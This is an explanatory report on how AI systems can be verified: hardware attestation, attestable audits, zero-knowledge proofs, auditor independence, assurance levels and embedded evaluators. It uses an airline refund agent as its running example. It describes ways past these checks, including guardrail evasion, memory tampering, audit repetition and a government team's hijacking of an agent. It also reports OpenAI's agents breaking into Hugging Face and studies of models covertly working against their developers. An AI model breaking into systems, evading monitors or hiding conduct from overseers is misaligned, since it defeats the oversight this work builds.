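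For the comparison in step 6 to be useful, the airline needs a good reason to expect that particular hash, because a hash doesn't show what a program does. If the operator publishes the source code, an expert can read it, compile it and check that it gives the same m. Otherwise, the airline has to trust an auditor's account of what the code does.

If the secret data s contains the agent's instructions, the operator could rewrite them without changing m, because m covers only f. To prevent this, f has to hash the instructions and include that hash in what the hardware signs.

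Secure hardware doesn't have to slow a model down much. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with a secure mode. Using a TEE reduced the model's output by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how commercial services work.

### Tying an audit result to a live model

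A model developer may refuse to give an auditor its model, while the auditor may refuse to give the developer its test questions, since the developer could train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the audit inside a TEE, where neither party can see the other's files. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Preparation is optional. The developer encrypts its model so that only the TEE can read it. A program in the TEE makes a quantised copy, and the attestation binds the hash of the copy to the hash of the original.
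2. In the audit, the developer uploads the quantised model and the auditor uploads the test program and test data. The TEE runs the test. The attestation binds the hashes of all three to the result, and goes into a public log.
3. During inference, when people use the model, the TEE fetches the earlier attestations from the log and refuses to run a model whose hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with an attestation that binds together the model, the user's prompt, the answer and the audit result.

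A user can keep the last attestation and show it to a regulator or a court. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use one after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had been audited.

A prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on Amazon's secure servers, which could not use a GPU inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). The table compares the prototype with the same model running on ordinary processors and on a GPU.

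| | TEE | Comparable processors, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.89 |
| Tokens (pieces of text) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By these figures, running the model in the TEE costs about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The introduction and conclusion of *Attestable Audits* give 21.7 times, but that matches the gap between ordinary processors and a GPU ($2.61 against $0.12), so 48 is the better figure. The TEE itself adds only a factor of 2.2, mainly because it needs a larger machine, and the rest comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times with a GPU that supports secure computing, and Cai and colleagues' measurements suggest it could be much lower than that.

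A thorough audit would be impractical at the prototype's speed. If each of 30,000 test conversations with the refund agent used 2,000 tokens, a single machine would need more than a year to process them, compared with about three and a half days for the GPU.

The preparation step also has a weakness, because its attestation proves only that the quantised copy came from the full model, not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues say that the step lets a developer deploy the full model while convincing others that an audit of the copy is a valid approximation. In the table, however, the quantised model in the TEE is 7.5 percentage points less accurate than the version on the GPU, although part of that gap may come from other differences between the two set-ups. An airline should insist that the auditor tests the version the airline will use.

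An operator could also repeat an audit until the agent passed. An agent that makes unauthorised refunds at a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 requests without one. If the operator ran 20 such audits with fresh requests and published only the best, it would have about a 64% chance of a clean result, even though every attestation was genuine. The remedy is to register each audit in the public log before it starts, so that missing results are visible.

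### A check that runs and a check that works

Jin and colleagues use attestation to prove that an agent's developer runs a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs or answers and can block unsafe ones. The guardrail is public, but the agent stays private. They tested this on Amazon's secure servers with an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source tool.

In tests, verification caught every change made to the guardrail's code (10 trials), the attestation document (100) and the agent's reply (100). Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25–38% slower, and creating each attestation took another tenth of a second. The larger machine used for the TEE cost 18.5 times as much per hour as one that could run the agent without a TEE, though still only $0.19.

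The guardrail, Llama Guard 3, is a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. It caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and the rest would reach the user with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Only 59% of the content it flagged was unsafe.

Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can deliberately find harmful answers that get through by experimenting on a private copy. Jin and colleagues therefore say that nobody should advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety. They recommend that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested thoroughly, but even these may miss many harmful answers.

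Attestation is more useful when someone has proved a property of the program. For the refund agent, a good candidate is the short payment program that keeps total refunds under a daily limit. The attestation shows that the operator's machine is running the program that the proof covers. The airline's bank could also release the key for authorising payments only to a program with the right hash. An operator who replaced the program then couldn't pay anyone, so the airline wouldn't have to notice the change in time.

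The experiment also shows that an attestation may cover little of an AI system. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside company's servers, not inside the TEE. The attested program specified which API to call and could check that it had reached the genuine one, but it could not show which model answered. Many refund agents probably also use a model hosted by a large developer. The airline would then have good evidence about the software around the model, but would have to take the developer's word about the model itself.

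### Attesting to properties

A plain attestation identifies a program, but people usually want to know about a model, such as how accurate it is or what data its developer trained it on. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) aims to make the claims on model cards checkable by running a measuring program inside a TEE. The program calculates the property, and the hardware signs the result along with the relevant hashes. An accuracy attestation binds a model to a test set and a score. Other attestations bind a model to its training data and settings, a dataset to facts such as its proportion of women, or an answer to the model and input that produced it.

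These attestations can be chained. If one links an answer to a model, and another links that model to a score of 95% on a test, a user knows that the answer came from a model that got that score. Duddu and colleagues add certificates from outside experts stating that the test data are suitable, because a hash can't show whether a benchmark measures anything worthwhile.

LAMINATOR ran only small models, the largest with about 15 million parameters, and did not use GPUs. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. Each attestation includes evidence that the GPU is genuine and in secure mode.

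Large datasets presented another difficulty because training programs often leave them on an ordinary disk, where someone who controls the machine could swap records after the TEE had checked them. Hashing each record as the program reads it prevents this, but programs often read records in random order, and combining the hashes in sequence would give a different result for every order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead attach each record's position in the dataset, i, to its contents, b, turn each pair into a large number, h(b, i), and multiply all the numbers together, keeping the remainder after division by a large prime. The result is the same in any reading order but changes if someone alters a record or moves it to a different position.

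The extra time depends on how often the system has to hash the model. A single prompt to Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds with attestation and 15 without, mostly because hashing the 15-gigabyte model takes about 27 seconds. A session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds with attestation and 227 without, because one hash covered the whole session. Chantasantitam and colleagues' abstract gives the overhead for common operations as less than 11%, but in their results it was 11.4% of the total time for this session. For a refund agent that runs all day, a single hash would add negligible time.

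### Changes after the hash

Hashing a model once and then using it for hours saves time, but it assumes that the model doesn't change after it is hashed. The hardware's measurement of the program has the same limitation, because it records only the program's initial state. Chantasantitam (2026), in *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, describes an attacker who loads a malicious model after the launch or corrupts the model's weights in memory. The TEE keeps out other software on the machine, but not an attacker who exploits a bug in the program inside it, and popular machine-learning libraries have had such bugs.

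An attacker may not need to change a file. Suppose the refund operator keeps a large model and a small one in the same TEE, and a routing program decides which handles each request. The start-up attestation would correctly list both models. An attacker who manipulated the routing could send every request to the small model, and the attestation would still be valid.

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system intended to cover what happens after start-up. Before deployment, a tool modifies the program so that every jump to a location chosen while the program is running, and nearly every write to memory, goes through a monitor. When a user requests an answer from a particular model, the monitor sets a flag to 1. If any other part of the program tries to write to the answer, or a jump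 goes somewhere it shouldn't, the flag changes to 0. The hardware then signs the flag together with the hashes of the input and output.

With the monitor, a request took 1.07 times as long on average for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network, both simple classifiers running on ordinary processors. The prototype does not yet support GPUs, so it cannot provide this protection for a large language model at a practical speed. Until a similar monitor can, a refund operator could restart the TEE and repeat the attestation every night. That would remove an intruder who had altered the program's memory, but it would not prevent another attack the next day.

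### Proofs that need no special hardware

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a secret model produced a certain result, without anyone having to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, typically a kind of hash. It then expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and generates a proof that a model matching the commitment satisfies them for the stated inputs and outputs. Anyone can check the proof with ordinary software without learning anything else about the model.

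*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (South et al., 2024) applies this method to test results, combining proofs of a model's outputs on a dataset into an attestation of its score. The refund operator could give the airline such a proof without revealing the model, and could not have faked the calculation.

The obstacle is the computing time required. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than using a TEE. The paper on EVOLVE, from November 2026, cites proofs of training that took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself, even for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. The paper on *PAL*M* reports that verifying a single training step takes about 15 minutes for VGG11, an image classifier from the 2010s. These figures are only a rough guide to the time needed to prove an evaluation, which is a different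 task from proving training.

If a zero-knowledge proof multiplied computing time by 1,000 and each refund conversation took 20 seconds to compute, proving the results of 30,000 test conversations would take one machine about 19 years. The operator would have to start again after each change to the model. For now, these proofs seem more suitable for small models, or for single decisions important enough to justify the extra computing time.

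Cryptographic proofs share some of the weaknesses of hardware attestation. A proof shows that the operator calculated a test score correctly, but not that the test was fair or that the operator published every result.

### Systems in use and on paper

Companies have adopted secure hardware for AI mainly to keep secrets. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes the software that runs on its servers so that outside researchers can inspect it, and a user's device sends a request only to servers that attest to running published software. The attestation supports Apple's promise that the servers use personal data only to answer the request and don't keep it, but it doesn't address the quality of the answers.

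Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for such a service rather than a running one. The design involves three parties: the user, the model's owner, and the company that runs the servers. A TEE would let the model process a user's data without the server company seeing either the data or the model. The hardware would attest to the code image, which is the exact software loaded into the TEE. Keeping the data encrypted even during the calculation would remove the need for a TEE, but the document describes such methods as too immature for AI models of realistic size.

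In this design, letting users check the attestation themselves is optional. If they can't check it, their data may still be safe, but they have to trust the model's owner as well as the server company. Attestation also helps the owner, which can use it to release the key to its model only to software it has approved. RAND strongly recommends secure hardware of this kind to protect models with dangerous capabilities from theft.

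Developers may install secure hardware to keep their models secret, which benefits them whether or not customers ask for it. They could then use the same hardware to attest to how a model behaved in tests, at little extra cost. It is less certain that they will, because they have little reason to prove which model is answering unless customers or regulators demand it.

### When the hardware has flaws

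All of these systems except zero-knowledge proofs assume that the secure hardware works as its manufacturer claims. Researchers published flaws in secure hardware in 2025 and 2026, as in earlier years. Some flaws let an attacker read secret data, which mainly threatens privacy. The most serious danger for attestation is that an attacker obtains a signing key, because they could then sign any statement and it would pass all of the airline's checks.

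Manufacturers can fix many flaws with new firmware and withdraw trust from old versions, so the airline has to check the signature, the firmware version and the manufacturer's current list of withdrawn keys. If a key is stolen, older attestations also become doubtful, because the thief can sign a document and backdate it. A public log helps because an attestation logged before the theft cannot be a later forgery.

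Flaws that can be exploited only with physical access to the machine are harder to deal with, and not all designs try. Schnabl and colleagues aim to resist attackers with physical access, while Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks in both *PAL*M* and the work on EVOLVE. Excluding them is reasonable if the danger comes from outside hackers, but less so if the operator is under suspicion and keeps the servers in its own building. In that case, the airline could require the operator to rent servers from a large cloud company, which has no stake in how many refunds the agent gets wrong.

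Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on secure hardware from several manufacturers. If the airline accepted only results that matched on all the systems, an operator would have to compromise all of them to fake a result. But every system would then hold the model and the test questions, and a flaw in any one system could expose both.

How much this matters depends on who might cheat and what they would gain. A refund operator trying to save money on computing would be unlikely to mount a sophisticated attack on a processor, so even imperfect hardware should deter it. A government relying on attestation to check another country's AI systems would have to assume a much more capable opponent.

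### What the refund agent's attestation would say

Suppose the operator runs the whole agent, including its language model, on secure hardware and uses the methods described above. When the agent handles a request, the airline could receive a document containing these lines.

| Line | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| A genuine processor and GPU, with current firmware, signed this document | Whether the hardware has flaws that the manufacturer has not found or fixed |
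| They started the program with hash A, which includes the payment limit | Whether the program has bugs, and whether anyone has exploited them since it started |
| The program loaded the model with hash B and the instructions with hash C | Whether a model with these hashes behaves well |
| In an audit, this program, model and set of instructions made no unauthorised refund in the 30,000 test requests with hash D | Whether the requests resemble real ones, whether the marking was correct, and whether the operator ran other audits |
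| The agent received request E, looked up booking record F and ordered a refund of €120 | Whether the booking record is accurate, the doctor's letter is genuine and the policy permits the refund |
| This document includes random number G, which the airline sent a moment ago | What the operator will run tomorrow |

The airline must also make sure that no payment can happen without such a document. Otherwise the operator could use the attested agent for some passengers and a cheaper one for the rest.

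The less the airline already trusts the operator, the more the attestation helps. The operator's safety case rested on at least ten claims, including that the test log contained no unauthorised refund and that the airline was running the tested version. The attestation supports both of these, because staff can't delete failures from an attested result or quietly reword the instructions. If the airline was 95% confident in each claim and the doubts were independent, becoming certain of those two would raise its confidence in all ten only from about 60% to 66%. But if it distrusted the operator and gave each of the two only a 50% chance, the attestation would raise its confidence from 17% to the same 66%. To raise its confidence further, the airline needs better evidence for the other eight claims, such as how closely the simulated passengers resemble real ones.

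## Who should vouch for an AI system, and what is their word worth?

Even with secure hardware, somebody has to judge whether the refund agent's test was a good one, and the airline will usually have to take that person's word. The judge might work for the operator, a firm the operator hires, a private verifier licensed by the government, or the government itself.

An auditor's approval is worth more when the auditor is strict. Suppose half of the refund agents on the market are good, meaning they make fewer than 1 unauthorised refund in 10,000 requests. A strict auditor approves 95% of the good agents and 10% of the bad ones, so an agent it approves has about a 90% chance of being good. A lenient auditor approves 99% of the good agents and 80% of the bad ones, so its approval raises the chance only from 50% to about 55%.

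Now suppose there are five strict auditors who make mistakes independently, and an operator can try each in turn until one approves. A bad agent has about a 41% chance of being approved by at least one of them. The chance that an approved agent is good drops from 90% to 71%, even though no auditor has lowered its standards.

### Access and independence

The table compares the four arrangements in their usual forms.

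| | What the examiner can see | Independence | Who decides what to publish | Consequences of a wrong verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-declaration | Everything | None | The company | Lawsuits or fines, if anyone finds out |
| Commissioned evaluation | What the contract allows | Relies on the company for fees, access or both | Both parties, by contract | Damage to the evaluator's reputation |
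| Licensed private verification | What the licensing rules require | The company usually pays, but a regulator supervises | The licensing rules | Loss of the licence |
| Government inspection | What the law compels or the company volunteers | No fee from the company, but political pressure is possible | The law and the agency | Mostly political |

The people with the best access to an AI system tend to have the most to gain from a good result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside auditors the kind of confidential access that accountants have to company finances. They found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of leading AI models still had only the access of an ordinary user.

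An assessor can depend on a developer for more than fees. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw both. METR has assessed some models without their developer's involvement, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but generally after release, when it can no longer influence the decision to release them.

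Government examiners can find faults that a developer has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, a US government centre, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. Its staff then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI had volunteered the access, so this was closer to an unpaid evaluation than to an inspection.

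Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do this work at scale, or keep up with the pace of new models. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI oversight. They also warn against leaving too much to the company, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case where regulators relied too heavily on a manufacturer to certify its own work.

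### Certifying a process or a system's behaviour

Many of the certificates a buyer will see cover an organisation rather than an AI system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. To be certified, the refund operator would have to show an outside certification body that it assesses the risks of its AI, makes named people responsible for them, monitors the results and corrects problems.

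The standard sets no maximum error rate. In principle, the operator could follow all its procedures, find that the agent makes an unauthorised refund in 1 in 500 requests, record this as an acceptable risk and keep its certificate. An attestation of behaviour would instead state the version of the agent, the test and the result.

A process certificate is still useful because it gives some evidence about future versions. An operator that reliably tests every change is more likely to catch a bad one. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking slow-changing things such as management and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or serious incident as it happens, and using automatic monitoring for anything that changes daily.

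They also describe four ways in which an auditor can be right about one component and wrong about the company. Each could happen with the refund agent:

- The auditor tests the web version, but the operator also runs a phone version with looser limits.
- The operator gives the agent a new tool after the audit.
- The agent and the booking system are each safe alone, but together they let a passenger change the card on a booking and then claim a refund to it.
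- The chat service is secure, but an intruder can reach the server that stores the agent's instructions.

A good management process makes all four less likely, but the airline can't infer an error rate from it. If the airline can have only one kind of evidence for the 1 in 10,000 claim, it should ask for the test.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance about a company's statement. For limited assurance, they mostly ask questions and look for inconsistencies, then report that they found nothing to suggest the statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to say that in their opinion the statement is correct. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

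The difference in work can be large. Suppose the operator's log shows no unauthorised refunds in 30,000 test requests, but the marking program missed 10. An auditor who rechecks 500 requests at random, which takes about 42 hours at five minutes each, has only a 15% chance of finding even one. To have a 95% chance, the auditor must recheck almost 7,800, which takes about 650 hours. An auditor who finds none in the shorter check can honestly say that nothing looked wrong, but an airline would be mistaken to take this to mean that the log is correct.

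Financial auditors have long struggled with this misunderstanding, which Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap." The public thinks an audit rules out fraud, while auditors see their job as more modest. Finding deliberate deception also takes different methods from finding careless mistakes, because someone who is hiding failures will keep them out of the sample.

### Four levels of AI audit

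Brundage and colleagues extend this distinction to AI with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. The levels apply to companies that develop the most capable models, not to a firm that builds a refund agent on someone else's model. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a firm can be fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model too.

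| Level | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; the system's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company conceals |
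| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some of the inner workings of the main systems; full safety cases; samples of training logs; decision records; staff from several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
| AAL-3 (high) | The full inner workings of all models; training data; internal messages about safety; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring and records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
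| AAL-4 (very high) | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering, and the hardware and buildings | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them | Evasion methods that well-funded experts have never thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly over several months, and checks that the audited model is the one in use. Both levels are suited to finding error and negligence rather than fraud.

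AAL-3 auditors also look for concealment. They stay for years, watch major decisions as the company makes them, and get their fees from someone other than the company. For AAL-4, several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 to check, for example, whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

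A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, which may be unfavourable. An AAL-3 audit could establish quite firmly that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might reach AAL-2 by mid-year. They put AAL-3 in early 2027 at best and AAL-4 in late 2027, and only if substantial investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

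The levels seem a useful vocabulary, mainly because auditors who use them have to state the assumptions behind a conclusion. But they rank audits by access and effort, and nobody could estimate an error rate for each level without a track record. Some contributors to the paper that proposed the levels work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out assessments of this kind. Others work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI and, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, helps to fund AVERI. These contributors know the work well, and their organisations would gain from more demand for it.

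### Would developers shop for lenient verifiers?

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a policy non-profit that in June 2025 proposed a market of independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic had described a similar idea in 2023. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, summarises how it would work:

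1. The government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes.
2. It licenses private organisations to verify whether AI developers meet them.
3. Developers who choose to join must get a certificate from one of these organisations, and in return get some protection from lawsuits.
4. A verifier whose clients fail to meet the standards can lose its licence.

Supporters want elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable and specialists to measure it. Private verifiers can pay for expertise and change their methods quickly, and competition should reward those who find better ways to test.

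Scholl thinks competition would reward leniency instead. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid credit-rating agencies to rate the bundles. If one agency refused a bundle the top rating, the bank could take its business to another. The agencies had government approval, as IVOs would. But the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while a strict agency would have lost customers at once. Scholl also points out that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of only $745,000.

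Freedman has the same worry. He told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, verifiers could come to depend on the big AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He and Scholl disagree about whether the threat of losing a licence would prevent this.

That probably depends on how soon a regulator could spot a lenient verifier. Refund errors are common enough to count. If a verifier approved an agent that makes an unauthorised refund in 1 of every 1,000 requests, then at 2,000 requests a day the agent would make about 60 such refunds a month, and a regulator could find some of them by checking a few thousand cases. Catastrophes would almost always be too rare to count. If a verifier's leniency raised the chance of a disaster from 1% to 2% a year, the regulator would wait 50 years on average to see one, and even then could not be sure that leniency had caused it. A licence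 based on outcomes should therefore work much better for refund agents than for the dangers that worry Scholl most. For those dangers, a regulator would have to judge the verifier's methods, which requires some of the expertise that governments were assumed to lack.

It also matters who suffers from a bad verdict. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products for the companies that make them. Companies will pay for a certificate if buyers avoid products without one. The airline likewise has good reason to prefer a strict auditor, because it would bear the losses from a bad refund agent. Scholl argues that the buyers of a powerful AI model may not mind a lenient auditor, since much of the harm could fall on other people.

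### Separating the auditor from the client

The airline's simplest protection is to choose and pay the auditor itself. This isn't practical when a model has millions of users, so people have proposed other ways to stop developers from choosing their own auditors.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a shared fund that selects and pays the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of capital spending would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even $10 million could pay for several AAL-2 audits a year.

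If a regulator assigns verifiers at random, a developer cannot choose a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to improve testing. That seems true only if clients are the only thing verifiers can compete for. They could compete on skill if the regulator planted faults and gave more assignments to the verifiers who found more of them.

Companies listed in the United Kingdom must change auditors after a set period, and Koivula and Tlaie want the same for AI. Brundage and colleagues would also require a cooling-off period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction.

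The United States created a board to oversee company auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They concede that financial auditors have still had conflicts of interest since those reforms.

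Some of the best evidence that such changes can work comes from a field experiment on pollution, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their emissions.

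The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. Repeat measurements may have been essential, and they are easier to make of smoke from a chimney than of an AI model's tendency to deceive people. They are also easier for a refund agent, since a second auditor can mark the same cases again.

### What the rules require

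**European Union.** The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for certain high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In most of these cases the developer examines its own system, signs a declaration and enters the system in an EU database, most of which is public. The technical file stays private, although authorities can demand it. Outside bodies must examine some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An airline's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Koivula and Tlaie note that a separate EU code of practice sets out when developers of general-purpose models need an independent assessment.

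In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on private verification that Anthropic and OpenAI supported. SB 813 establishes a framework for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry should make it easier to find out who an auditor is, but being listed doesn't prove that an auditor does good work. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards IVOs, according to CNBC.

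**United States.** Federal law does not require AI models to be audited. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes IVOs, in Congress in July 2026. Fathom helped draft the bill. For now, the closest thing to a national standard is a one-page accord that President Trump presented to technology companies on 29 September. It encourages them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and CNBC reports that the companies still had to settle how to fund evaluators, how much to show them and how they should report.

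Together, these rules leave the developers of the most capable models considerable freedom to decide who examines them and on what terms. The companies' own commitments therefore matter more than they would in aviation or medicine.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

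Anthropic chose staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for this work itself because of the urgency, but gave CNBC no further comment when asked. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It was also in talks with METR and other non-profits that planned to use their own funds.

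Drawing on its work at Anthropic, METR reported in November on how much the company was using AI to develop new models faster. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds its successors without human help, and led to calls for regulation.

OpenAI had given outsiders access before Altman's promise. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it invited two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit to investigate. They took no payment and had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Their report, published in August, still revealed the scale of the incident, according to an OpenAI researcher.

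That researcher was Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. At the start of October OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave was his communication with METR. He said it gave no details, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any company secrets.

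OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to tell who is right. Either way, remaining staff may now hesitate to speak frankly to an evaluator, as the three warned in their letter.

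On 16 November the company announced its first four embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It sets its own priorities within that run, but had proposed a much broader survey.
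- **Transluce** has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion.

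Apollo's terms show why the details of such a contract matter. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect the conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

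These protections are reasonable for what Apollo finds, but they do less for what it never sees. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record of its own, and it has no access to Slack, the messaging service where such a record might be. It can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches it, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

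OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is less patient, and objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams too. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as it discloses.)

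The November assessments seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. Assessors see training records and unreleased models, which goes beyond AAL-1, but each assessment covers a narrow subject, and thezvi notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Access like an employee's, with internal messages and unrestricted conversations, would be closer to AAL-3. OpenAI ties the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, which require much less than Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to start a second assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

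## Do certificates and proofs change how far people trust and rely on AI?

A strict audit helps the refund operator's customers only if the certificate changes what they do. They may report more trust in a certified system or rely on it more, but neither change helps much unless they also rely more on better systems than on worse ones. Most experiments on certificates measure stated trust and some measure reliance, but very few measure whether people rely more on better systems.

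### Why a certificate might work

The operator knows how good its refund agent is, but the airline doesn't. Signalling theory, from economics, studies how the better-informed side can convince the other. Tausch and colleagues quote a definition of signals as "actions that parties take to reveal their true type". Without a signal, buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and will pay only what an average one is worth, so sellers of good products may leave the market. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) applies the idea to AI products, whose quality users often can't check even after using them.

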